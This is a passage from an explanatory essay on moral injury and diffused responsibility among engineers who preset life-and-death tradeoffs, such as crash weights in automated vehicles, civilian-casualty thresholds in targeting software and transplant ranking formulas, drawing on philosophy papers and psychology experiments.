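# Moral injury and diffused responsibility among engineers who write life-and-death tradeoffs into AI systems

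## What it means to write a life-and-death choice into software

Some automated systems act where people may die, and they act too quickly or too often for a person to judge each case, so their engineers have to decide the hard cases beforehand. A preset tradeoff is a rule, weight or threshold, fixed before any emergency, that determines how a system distributes risk of death among people. The engineer who writes one is usually far from anyone it affects. Colleagues approve it, a customer switches the system on, and years may pass before the machine acts. These are all forms of distance, which here means whatever stands between a person's act and a death, whether time, space, other people or a machine.

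Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is deeply wrong, or from being betrayed by a trusted authority. Clinicians developed the idea while working with soldiers, and researchers have since applied it to nurses, refugees and prisoners. Whether engineers experience it is an open question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from people who do other kinds of work.

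### Three kinds of preset tradeoff

Automated vehicles are the best-known case. A human driver about to crash decides on the spot, if there is time. Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a programmer defined an automated vehicle's choice "ahead of time", perhaps years before. In Goodall's example, an oncoming bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash but has a small chance of avoiding a crash altogether.

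To choose, the software needs a way to compare paths, and Goodall offers a primitive one. For each path, the software multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The car then takes the path with the lowest total. Estimating the probabilities is the hardest part technically, but the hardest part morally is setting the severities, because somebody has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

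Targeting software can include a limit, set by commanders, on civilian casualties. The program estimates how many civilians a strike would kill. If the estimate is below the limit, the strike goes forward for ordinary approval; if it is above, the software blocks the strike or refers it to someone more senior. United States forces have used such a limit, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Engineers seldom choose the limit, but they decide how the program handles uncertainty in the estimate. If the limit is five and the estimate runs from three to eight, the strike goes through if the code uses the low end of the range and is stopped if it uses the high end.

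Hospitals and transplant networks rank patients when treatment is scarce. The formula that ranked lung transplant candidates in the United States from 2005 to 2023 weighted the danger of dying on the waiting list twice as heavily as expected survival after surgery. Someone had to choose that ratio, and a different one would have sent some of the lungs to other people.

The three cases differ in whether the person who dies is killed or not saved. Hawkins (2026), in *Moral Injury in Elite Sport*, repeats the writer Atsushi Shibaoka's contrast between war, where morally injurious events often involve taking life, and medicine, where they involve failing to save it. A casualty limit belongs with war and a ranking score with medicine. Crash-path selection doesn't fit neatly with either, since software that steers away from one person may steer into another.

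### One weight over a thousand crashes

Changing a single number can change whom a car's software puts at risk. In an invented example, a car in an unavoidable emergency has two possible paths. Path A carries a 10% risk of killing its one passenger, and Path B carries a 4% risk of killing each of two pedestrians. The software multiplies each person's risk by a weight for that kind of person, adds up the results for each path, and takes the path with the lower total. The passenger's weight stays at 1.

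| Pedestrian weight | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Path taken | Expected deaths in 1,000 such events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.04 × 1.0 = 0.08 | B | 80 pedestrians |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.12 | A | 100 passengers |

Raising the weight from 1.0 to 1.5 spares 80 pedestrians on average but kills 100 more passengers, so total deaths rise by 20. An engineer could still defend the higher weight because the passengers chose the ride and benefit from it, while the pedestrians did neither. In a later paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) makes the related point that counting every life equally seems less fair when the people who bear a risk may not be the people who gain from it.

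The decision reverses at a weight of 1.25, so raising the weight from 1.0 to 1.2 changes nothing, while raising it from 1.2 to 1.3 reverses the decision in all 1,000 events. Real emergencies would vary, so a small change would reverse only the decisions that were nearly balanced. The weight's effect is hard to see in any one crash because, even on path B, there is about a 92% chance that both pedestrians live if the two risks are independent. The effect of the engineer's choice shows up in the totals, which people at the scene don't see.

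Writers on automated cars often use the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto one. Goodall objects that it allows only two options, makes their outcomes certain and assumes perfect knowledge. A real vehicle might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that trolley problems for cars do not seem to offer anything new to ethical theory or to the programming of vehicles. Goodall would still use them for stress tests. For instance, a car that always minimises total harm would always hit a motorcyclist who wears a helmet rather than one who does not, which many people would call unfair.

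Goodall says engineers mostly manage risk, and a patent awarded to Google gives an example. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and the software must decide whether to move into the left lane for a better view. The patent lists bad events, each with a magnitude, a probability and a penalty that is the product of the two. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing what the camera can see from its current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which is also a penalty of 1. Goodall warns that the figures are only examples and may never have run in a car. Even so, the format puts a pedestrian's life and a camera's view on the same scale, where one can offset the other.

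Another patent describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a truck on one side and a small car on the other. The software moves the car away from the truck, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them agreed to this transfer of risk. The engineer who tunes the lane position does it as routine work, without facing a dilemma, and may not be able to identify a moment when they made the decision.

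### Weights that nobody writes down

Goodall favours explicit risk tables partly because people can inspect them. After a crash, investigators could request the vehicle's calculations, trace why it swerved and adjust the magnitudes in the table. Machine-learning systems are much harder to inspect, because a system that learns from recorded driving, or from doctors' past decisions, stores what it has learned across a very large number of internal values, and no single value sets the weight given to, for example, a pedestrian.

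A learned system still makes the tradeoff. If it reliably takes path A in the invented emergency above, it behaves as though pedestrians had a weight above 1.25, and a tester could find the threshold by varying the risks until the system switched paths. The tradeoff is also preset, as long as the learning ends before the car reaches the road. The authorship is different, though. Engineers chose the training examples, the measure of success and the test that the system had to pass before release, but none of them can point to a line of code and say who wrote the number.

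When nobody has set an explicit number for a tradeoff, some engineers may feel innocent, while others may feel worse because they released a tradeoff that nobody examined and nobody can now justify.

### Moral injury and related terms

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, brought the term moral injury into use in 1994. In his account, moral injury occurs when the stakes are high and a person with legitimate authority, such as a commanding officer, betrays what is right. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* (Lathouwers and Molendijk, 2025) retells the case that opens Shay's book. Soldiers followed orders to fire on boats where enemy fighters were supposedly unloading weapons, but the people on board were civilians. Superiors told the soldiers that it was okay, and officers received medals.

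The clinical psychologist Brett Litz and several colleagues gave the now dominant account of moral injury in 2009. They defined it as the lasting impact of doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deeply held moral beliefs. It does not require betrayal by a superior. In *Moral Injury*, Litz and Walker (2025) give the example of a man who parked after work and opened his car door without checking the mirror. A child on a bicycle rode into the door and died.

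Shay's account could fit an engineer whose manager promised that a provisional weight would never leave the test track and then shipped it, and Litz's could fit one who chose the weight and later read the crash report. Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, argue that the field lost something when it moved from Shay's focus on broken relationships to damage to an individual's beliefs. On their view, a researcher studying engineers should ask about the firm as well as the engineer's conscience.

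It is less clear how much the source of blame affects what people feel. Lathouwers and Molendijk asked members of the Dutch armed forces to imagine two incidents in which civilians were harmed, and varied whether the participants themselves or others were at fault. Scores on a moral injury questionnaire did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, though, because imagined guilt is a poor substitute for real guilt.

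A potentially morally injurious event can cause moral injury but does not always do so, and the same crash report might distress one engineer and not another. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that health workers who limit access to treatment during mass-casualty triage may feel that they violated their own beliefs even when they followed medical codes of ethics. A hospital's engineers could presumably feel the same about a ranking score that passed every review.

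There is serious reason to doubt that moral injury applies to these engineers. Litz and Walker place moral harms on a continuum. At the mild end are continuing worries such as global warming, where a person's "agency is distal" and the frustration is fleeting. At the severe end are alarming, self-contained events in which the person was an agent or a victim. A preset tradeoff seems to belong at the mild end when an engineer writes it, because it hasn't yet harmed anyone at a particular time. It may move toward the severe end once an investigator ties a named person's death to a particular weight, because the engineer can then connect their own act to a specific event and victim.

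Moral distress is the strain of believing one knows the right act while being prevented from doing it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton described it in nurses in 1984. *Moral Injury in Gaza* gives the example of a nurse who believes in telling patients the truth, but whose hospital's practice is to back a family that asks staff to hide a terminal diagnosis. Jameton's definition leaves out people who cannot tell what is right, as VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*. Under this definition, an engineer who is sure of 1.5 but is ordered to enter 1.0 has moral distress, while one who is torn between the two has a dilemma. VanderWeele and colleagues would count both as distress, and they treat moral injury as distress that persists.

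Two more terms describe how a person might avoid such feelings. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people who share a decision or task each feel less responsible for it, as when eight reviewers sign off on a casualty threshold and each assumes that the other seven checked it. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves, such as using euphemisms or passing responsibility to others. An engineer does both by filing expected deaths under "residual risk" and adding that the legal department chose the figure.

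### How moral injury differs from post-traumatic stress disorder

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and moral injury often follow the same event and share some symptoms, such as low mood. VanderWeele and colleagues distinguish them by what each requires. PTSD requires that a person keep re-experiencing the event and avoid reminders of it, and fear is a large part of the condition. Moral injury requires neither and may involve little fear, but it always concerns right and wrong or someone's goodness. An earthquake survivor, for example, can have PTSD without facing any moral question. *Moral Injury and Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder in War* (Zasiekina, Zasiekin and Kuperman, 2026) lists guilt, shame, anger, disgust and a sense of betrayal as the characteristic feelings of moral injury.

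A PTSD diagnosis requires exposure to a traumatic event, and an engineer who reads once, at a desk, about a stranger's death would usually not meet that requirement. Litz and Walker hold that a person can have clinically significant moral injury without meeting it. A company that screened its staff only for PTSD could therefore miss moral injury.

Moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis. In September 2025, the American Psychiatric Association expanded code Z65.8 in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, from religious and spiritual problems alone to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem" (Moon and Keefe-Perry, 2026, *Moral orienting systems*). According to *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025), a moral problem may be a dilemma, moral distress or moral injury. Z codes let clinicians record a problem that deserves attention without diagnosing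 a disorder, so the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health headline *‘Moral injury’ officially recognized as mental health condition* goes too far. Clinicians also have no agreed threshold for deciding who has moral injury.

### Two expectations about distance

An engineer who never sees a victim, shares the decision with colleagues and leaves the act to a machine might be expected to feel less responsible, take less care over the number and suffer less afterwards. There are hints of this among people who write algorithms. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a class that discussed whether someone who only designs an algorithm is accountable for its use. At first, the students usually answered that only the users could be. These were opening remarks in a lecture, from people who had harmed nobody, so they show only how readily the excuse comes to mind. *Excuses, excuses*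 blames the market, which it says sidelines AI developers as moral agents and lets them be unthinking about their responsibilities.

The rival expectation is that distance makes engineers uneasy and that they eventually refuse the work, whether by objecting, asking for other work or resigning. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on operators who supervise groups of drones, sets out both views. Many people assume that removing operators from danger and from the immediate chain of events protects them from guilt, and some ethicists partly base a duty to use remote weapons on that assumption. Research on drone crews challenges it. The operators see people up close but cannot help them, and they lack the sense of moral permission that soldiers often draw from facing danger themselves. Only the second part of this explanation applies to engineers, who also face no danger but do not see anyone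 up close. If distance troubles them, it must do so in some other way.

Both expectations could hold for the same person at different times. Someone might set a weight with hardly a thought, as the lane-position example suggests, and be unable to stop thinking about it after a death. Separating the two expectations requires evidence about how people choose when they program a machine in advance, and about what engineers feel and do once they know about the harm. Experimenters have gathered the first kind of evidence, but there is much less of the second.

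No published study appears to have measured moral injury in engineers who write life-and-death tradeoffs into software. Litz and Walker screened 288 empirical papers on moral injury and judged 14 acceptably sound. Nine of those were about veterans, three about refugees, one about health workers and one about former prisoners. *Confronting Moral Injury in Higher Education and Engineering Education* (2026) calls moral injury "underexplored in engineering", but it deals with students and teachers.

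The nearest evidence concerns milder strain in work with lower stakes. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), AI practitioners describe "ethical fatigue", or being worn down by caring about ethics in workplaces that put delivery first. For *Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (2024), Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues spent five weeks on site with two technical teams in a European city government and conducted 13 interviews. One team had built a model that measured sidewalk widths to help wheelchair users, then realised that it could also pick out badly parked bicycles and misplaced flower pots. One data scientist wondered afterwards, "Should we even do this?" A colleague whose role was to keep the team's ethics work going said that the title felt heavy. Engineers who set casualty thresholds might be expected to worry more, but these teams had been through workshops designed to make them notice such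 problems, and many engineers have not. Moon and Keefe-Perry describe an Occupational Moral Injury Scale, designed for any workplace, which researchers could give to a team that writes crash weights or ranking scores.

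## Deciding in advance instead of in the moment

When engineers preset a tradeoff, time passes between their choice and any death it causes. An engineer who decides how a car's software weighs harms in a crash has months to think, while a driver who swerves has a second or two. But the engineer doesn't know who will be in the road, as the driver does, and the decision applies to every car that runs the software. Having time to think might make engineers more careful, but not knowing the victims might make it easier to forget that people will die.

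Deciding for many cars at once also removes the tempting excuse that the rule will probably never run. Suppose each car has a 0.01% chance of ever meeting a certain kind of collision. An engineer who programmed a single car could reasonably expect that collision never to happen. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, the philosophers Francis and Karhu (2023) calculate that if the company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them meets the collision falls to about 0.0045%. On average, it would happen ten times. The engineer can be practically certain that the rule will decide who gets hurt, and almost as certain that they won't be there when it does.

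### Cooperation when people program a vehicle

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) offers the most direct comparison between programming a machine and acting on the spot, using people who either programmed a simulated car or drove it. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first of its five experiments, which involved 96 Americans recruited online. Each participant played with three others. When the car stopped, the participant could turn on the air conditioner, which was more comfortable, or leave it off, which was better for the environment. Half decided at the stop, and the other half programmed the decision beforehand. The scenario came up ten times, and the players chose simultaneously without communicating.

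This is a social dilemma, where each person does better by being selfish but everyone does better if nobody is. With invented numbers, suppose running the air conditioner gives the person who runs it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the four players. Each player gains 2 points by switching it on, whatever the others do. But if all four switch it on, each gains 3 points and loses 4.

People who programmed the car left the air conditioner off significantly more often than people who drove it, whether they rated themselves as selfish or selfless. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to expect programmers to be more selfish. The researchers think programming makes the short-term selfish reward less salient. A driver at a red light is hot now,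 but someone programming the car beforehand is not, so they find it easier to consider everyone's interests.

The other four experiments brought the total to 1,225 volunteers. According to Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the second supported the explanation about short-term rewards. In the third, participants could reprogram the car during the game and still cooperated more than drivers did, so the effect doesn't depend on a binding choice. In the fourth, people adjusted their programs after seeing how other players behaved, and in the fifth, the same effect appeared in an abstract game without cars.

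Psychologists disagree about whether reflection generally makes people more cooperative. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) describes two rival theories. In one, people cooperate out of habit, and thinking gives them time to find reasons not to. In the other, people's first impulse is selfish, and they need self-control to overcome it. Isler and colleagues found selfish intuitions and only weak cooperative habits, which fits the results with the cars.

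One obstacle to applying these results to engineers is that the participants had money at stake, not lives. De Melo told the Army Research Laboratory that people want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible, even at the driver's expense, but want their own car to protect its driver. Someone who gives up air conditioning in advance might not give up their own safety. Another obstacle is conformity. The same three researchers later studied life-and-death settings, and *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common* (2021), from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, reports that people tend to conform to what others have programmed. The researchers suggest that campaigns about peers who chose self-sacrifice could lead more owners to choose it. An engineer with months to decide also has time to find out what other manufacturers do, and might copy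 a rival's weight instead of working out a defensible one.

The other obstacle is that the participants played the car's owner, who faces a different temptation from an engineer. The owner is tempted during the drive and can avoid that by programming the car beforehand, but an engineer feels pressure from a release date or an impatient customer most strongly while setting the number. If the proposed explanation is right, deciding in advance does little to protect an engineer's judgement and may expose it to the reward most likely to distort it. De Melo and colleagues did not test this, but they cautioned that governments, manufacturers and owners with competing interests may share such decisions in practice.

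Automation can also make people less considerate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 300 people in pairs remotely drove robotic vehicles in a game that sometimes required one of them to give way. Automatic braking made them more willing to give way, but assistance that replaced the driver's own choice weakened reciprocity between them. The participants used the system but didn't program it, so the result is better evidence about users than about engineers.

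### Time to think and point of view

De Melo and colleagues varied when people decided. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) instead varied how long people had to make hypothetical life-and-death decisions. In seven studies, participants looked at two pictures of a crash and chose which outcome a self-driving car should produce. In most of the online studies, half had five seconds to choose and half had thirty. The researchers also asked participants to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer.

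Frank and colleagues' first study set one passenger against one pedestrian. Under time pressure, 21.5% of participants sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. Neither choice saves more lives, so the extra time brought people closer to treating the two lives alike. The third study added a second passenger, so that sparing the pedestrian meant killing both passengers. Among participants who imagined being the pedestrian, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 4.3% under time pressure to 60.0% with more time. Among observers it rose from 26.4% to 42.2%, so most observers with more time still chose to spare the pedestrian. The researchers conclude that hurried people follow a simple rule against harming pedestrians and that people with more time weigh the number of lives.

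The survey software in the online studies let people overrun the timer, so the researchers later removed anyone in the fast group who took seven seconds or more and anyone in the slow group who answered too quickly. This excluded 198 of the 807 participants in the first study. People who choose to think for a long time may differ from those who don't, so some of the gap between the groups may come from who was left in each. The seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem by enforcing the time limit and excluding nobody. Its 128 participants made 84 decisions each. Observers sacrificed pedestrians in 38.8% of hurried decisions and 49.6% of unhurried ones. Overall, time pressure reduced the odds of sacrificing a pedestrian by 29%, about half the 56% reduction in the first study.

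In the laboratory, the imagined point of view mattered more than the time limit. The odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian were nearly three times as high when they imagined being the passenger as when they imagined being the pedestrian. Time to think narrowed this gap from about 23 percentage points to about 15. In the pooled online studies, observers answered much as passengers did, perhaps because most participants often travelled by car. An engineer who drives to work and tests the software from inside the vehicle may also lean towards the passenger, and months of reflection might not correct a bias that the engineer hasn't noticed.

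In Frank and colleagues' fifth study, 302 people chose whether a self-driving car should spare its one passenger or one pedestrian. Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would spare the passenger. The picture showed no steering wheel, so the passenger had no more control in the front than in the back. The researchers suggest that participants held the front-seat passenger more responsible for being where a driver would be. The picture did not show the engineer, who would have had far more influence over the car's path than the passenger in either seat.

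Thirty seconds alone with a picture is a poor substitute for a development schedule that involves test results, colleagues and lawyers. Everyone in these studies also chose a rule for a machine, so the results isolate the effect of time to think and don't show how a person would act at the wheel.

### When it may be right to program a wrong act

Engineers might try to settle a crash weight by asking what a good driver would do. Francis and Karhu call the principle behind this approach the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that programming a machine to do something in a given situation is permissible if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. They argue that the thesis is false because programming differs from acting. Someone who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake rather than causing it to brake once, and that disposition may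 operate many times or never.

A rule can affect people's behaviour before it is ever applied, if they know about it. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department whose robots respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, killing kidnappers and hostages alike. If the department publicises the rule, it may prevent kidnappings altogether, so programming the robots this way may be permissible. An officer facing an actual kidnapping could not justify ordering the same attack on those grounds, since it would be too late to deter anyone. This argument could matter for some weapons, but it has little bearing on crash weights or ranking scores, because the people at risk seldom know the rule and could rarely avoid the harm if they did.

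Their other argument depends on not knowing who the victims will be, and it applies more widely. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB. All have a disease that will soon enter one of three equally likely stages, the same stage for all three. Each stage matches one blood type and kills the two patients who don't have it. A drug reverses this, killing the matching patient and saving the other two. A medical robot can give the drug to all three patients or to none.

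| Stage of the disease | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A doctor who knows the stage may not give the drug, because that would mean knowingly killing one healthy patient to save two others.
2. A doctor who does not know the stage may give the drug, because it cuts each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third.
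3. Someone who programs the robot before the disease develops is as ignorant as the doctor who does not know the stage.
4. The programmer may therefore have the robot give the drug, even though the stage will be known by then and a doctor at the bedside would have to refuse.

Critics are most likely to attack the claim about the ignorant doctor, who knows the drug will kill someone. Francis and Karhu defend it by splitting the drug into three, one for each patient. Giving Ali his own drug halves his risk of death and affects nobody else. This is like operating on an unconscious man who has a two-thirds chance of dying of cancer and a one-third chance of dying in surgery, which most people would accept. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three drugs at once has the same effect as giving the original one.

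Francis and Karhu claim only that a rule gains some justification from being in everyone's interest beforehand, and they leave open whether that is always enough. They also set aside machines that a customer uses in ways the programmer did not intend. Their argument could still give an engineer some comfort, because a person who could never bring themselves to steer a car into a stranger may have done nothing wrong by programming a car that one day does so.

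### Programmers who can predict which group will bear the risk

That comfort depends on how little the programmer knows. Suppose the hospital's records show that the disease reaches stage A in 80% of cases and each of the other stages in 10%. The drug still reduces the deaths from two to one, but it raises Ali's risk of death from 20% to 80% while cutting Bianca's and Annabelle's from 90% to 10%. The programmer can no longer tell Ali that the rule was in his interest. The drug is in Ali's interest only if stage A is less than 50% likely. Otherwise, the programmer needs a different justification, such as the smaller number of deaths.

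Crash weights often raise the same difficulty. In the invented emergency described earlier, one path carries a 10% risk to one passenger and the other carries a 4% risk to each of two pedestrians. A person equally likely to be any of the three would face a risk of about 3.3% on the first path and 2.7% on the second, and would prefer the second. But a person who always walks faces a 4% risk on the second path and none on the first. An engineer working on an expensive car for a city where most people walk knows roughly who will be outside it.

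A casualty limit in targeting software fits the argument even less well. The programmer can usually predict that civilians living near the targets will bear the risk, while the troops the strike protects live elsewhere. Ranking scores fall in between. Anyone might need a transplant, but a designer who knows how the formula treats each diagnosis can predict which patients it will move down the list. In such cases, test results may already have shown which group the victims would come from, even if an engineer can truthfully say that nobody knew their names.

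### Published objections

The philosopher Johann Frick holds that a procedure is permissible only if every stage is justifiable to each person at the time it happens, including stages that a machine carries out. His example is a machine that picks ten of a hundred paraplegic children by fair lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Before the draw, each child might be better off accepting a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death. Frick thinks that starting the machine would still be wrong, for the same reason that a doctor would be wrong to experiment on the ten.

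Francis and Karhu reply that only people's actions need justifying. They imagine a button that kills ten of the children at random, after which doctors learn the cure from the bodies. No one imposes a burden on a child already picked by the lottery, so each stage after the button passes Frick's test, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong as starting the machine. Something other than the test must explain why it is wrong, perhaps that it uses children's bodies as material. The reply is persuasive about this example but awkward for engineers, because if nothing the machine does can be justified or unjustified, the people who programmed and deployed it bear the whole burden of justification.

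A different objection comes from a principle that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend. If you know you would reach the same verdict however the uncertainty turned out, you should reach it now. The programmer of the medical robot knows that a doctor would refuse to give the drug at stages A, B and AB, so the programmer should refuse too. Francis and Karhu reply that delivering millions of aspirin pills for minor headaches adds traffic that is bound to kill a few people. The principle therefore implies that anyone who would save one known person instead of curing any number of headaches should want the deliveries to stop, but hardly anyone does.

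Some cases suggest that a policy isn't justified just because it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill describe a community that fits its ambulances with an automatic braking system that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would kill a greater number of patients on board. The system raises every resident's chance of survival, but installing it still seems wrong. This example is the most troubling for engineers because it closely resembles the weights given to lives in real crash software. Francis and Karhu acknowledge it and take no position on how far their argument extends. Utilitarians, who judge acts by total welfare, have the opposite objection. They would let the doctor who knows the stage give the drug, so they see no difference for the argument to explain.

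Another problem arises when people can override the machine. If the robot is about to kill Ali and the programmer can stop it, the programmer apparently should, which makes programming it that way irrational. Francis and Karhu suggest either limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override or comparing the program to a fair lottery. People should honour a fair lottery's result even if they would otherwise have shared the prize equally.

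Engineers can often change their systems after release. Car companies send software updates, and hospitals can change a ranking formula. An engineer who studies the first year of crashes, sees who is dying and leaves the weighting unchanged has made another decision, with much more knowledge. The engineer may have made the original choice in ignorance, but that doesn't excuse the later one.

### How the public judges engineers

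If Francis and Karhu are right, a programmer sometimes has more freedom than a person at the scene, but the public seems inclined to allow the programmer less. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will hit a wall and kill the four miners aboard if nobody acts. Switching it to a side rail will save them but kill a miner who is working there.

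Each participant read one of four versions. In the first three, the switch was operated by a repairman, an advanced repair robot, or the same robot with a statement that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, the robot was at the switch, but participants judged the engineers for how they programmed it. All participants answered yes or no to whether it was morally permissible to redirect the train (or, in the fourth version, to program the robot to redirect it) and whether it should be done.

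| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of programmers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The differences among the four groups are statistically significant on both questions (p = 0.034 and p = 0.006), but the difference between the engineers and the repairman, which matters most for engineers, is borderline. Approval was 8.2 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the repairman on permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 points lower on what should be done (p = 0.058). The evidence is stronger for the 13.4-point gap on the "should" question between the engineers and the robot whose programmers went unmentioned (p = 0.001). Chen and Xie call the shift towards rule-based judgement marked, which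 is rather strong for gaps of this size. Nearly two-thirds of participants still approved of what the engineers did.

Chen and Xie expected stricter judgement because programmers have time, resources and foresight that a first responder lacks. They offer two explanations for what they found. Participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to letting a machine make such a decision at all. The written answers give limited help in choosing between these explanations. Objections to robots making life-and-death decisions appeared in 12.4% of answers about the programmed robot but only 5.6% of answers about the engineers. The idea that switching the train is active killing appeared in 12.0% of answers about the engineers and 14.2% of those about the repairman, compared with 7.2% for each version of the robot. Some participants seem to have seen writing the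 program as much like pulling the lever. However, a language model sorted these answers, and Chen and Xie treat the analysis as exploratory. Telling half the participants that the robot would face this choice only once would better test whether the standing rule is what bothers people.

Another result, which bears more directly on moral injury, is that eighty-nine participants said redirecting the train was impermissible but should be done anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma, the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. An engineer who thinks this way could set the weight they believe is best, never wish they had chosen differently, and still feel they had done something wrong.

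Chen and Xie did not survey engineers, and participants' knowledge of AI did not detectably affect their answers. If the borderline gap is real, an engineer whose software kills someone can expect less understanding than a driver who made the same choice in a panic. Relatives and colleagues might judge the engineer this way, as well as strangers, and an engineer who agreed with them would have broken their own moral rule as well as the public's. Some engineers might take more care over the number because they expect to answer for it.

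Others might prefer not to write a number. The mine-train story did not specify whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. Chen and Xie suspect that people would judge an explicit rule more strictly because it looks more deliberate. If so, a company could reduce the blame on its engineers by training a system instead of writing down a number.

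## Sharing the decision with a group

An engineer rarely settles a crash weight or a casualty threshold alone. Someone proposes a value, colleagues review it, and a manager or safety board approves the release. Each of them might feel less guilty because others took part. Or they might feel just as guilty but conclude that refusing would change nothing, since the others would approve the number anyway. The distinction matters for moral injury because someone who reasons the second way can agree to something they still find deeply wrong.

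### Bystanders in an emergency

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began research on diffusion of responsibility in the late 1960s by staging emergencies. Newspapers had reported that almost 40 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and did nothing, although later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses. In Darley and Latané's best-known experiment, students heard someone over an intercom apparently having a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

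*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that people are generally less likely to help when others are present. Obvious danger can weaken the effect. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment led by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. A number on a slide in a design review does not make danger obvious, so reviewers may respond more like the people who saw the skinny man.

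In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) sets out the three explanations psychologists usually give for the effect. People fear looking foolish if nothing is wrong, they take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and they feel less responsible when others are present. All three could affect a junior engineer who is uneasy about a threshold and sees seven colleagues nodding.

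Campos-Mercade tested a fourth explanation, that people hold back in the hope that someone else will bear the cost of helping. In the experiment, a "victim" lost money over time until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Most people paid immediately when nobody else could, but they waited when there were two bystanders and waited longer when there were four. Victims still got help sooner and more often in the larger groups. About 30% of participants never helped anyone, and larger groups were more likely to include at least one person who would. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern with gifts of money. Each person gave less often in larger groups but recipients ended up better off, so individual reluctance doesn't show that a group will fail to help.

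### Eight people and eight mice

Engineers who approve a preset tradeoff help to cause a harm, unlike bystanders, who fail to stop one they didn't cause. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested a situation closer to the engineers' position in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered 252 people, mostly undergraduates, 10 euros each to agree to the killing of mice.

Participants read that the mice were young and healthy and would live for about two years if spared. They also read how the gas would kill the mice and watched a video of four mice dying. Of the participants, 124 each decided alone whether one mouse would die. The other 128 were split into groups of eight, each with eight mice, and group members chose simultaneously without talking. Anyone who agreed to the killing received 10 euros and anyone who refused received nothing, whatever the rest of their group chose.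 In a group, all eight mice were killed if at least one person agreed.

Among people who decided alone, 46.0% agreed, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04). All of the groups' mice died. The laboratories that supplied the mice would otherwise have gassed them because they were unsuitable for research, so the experiment saved the ones that participants spared. Participants learned this only afterwards.

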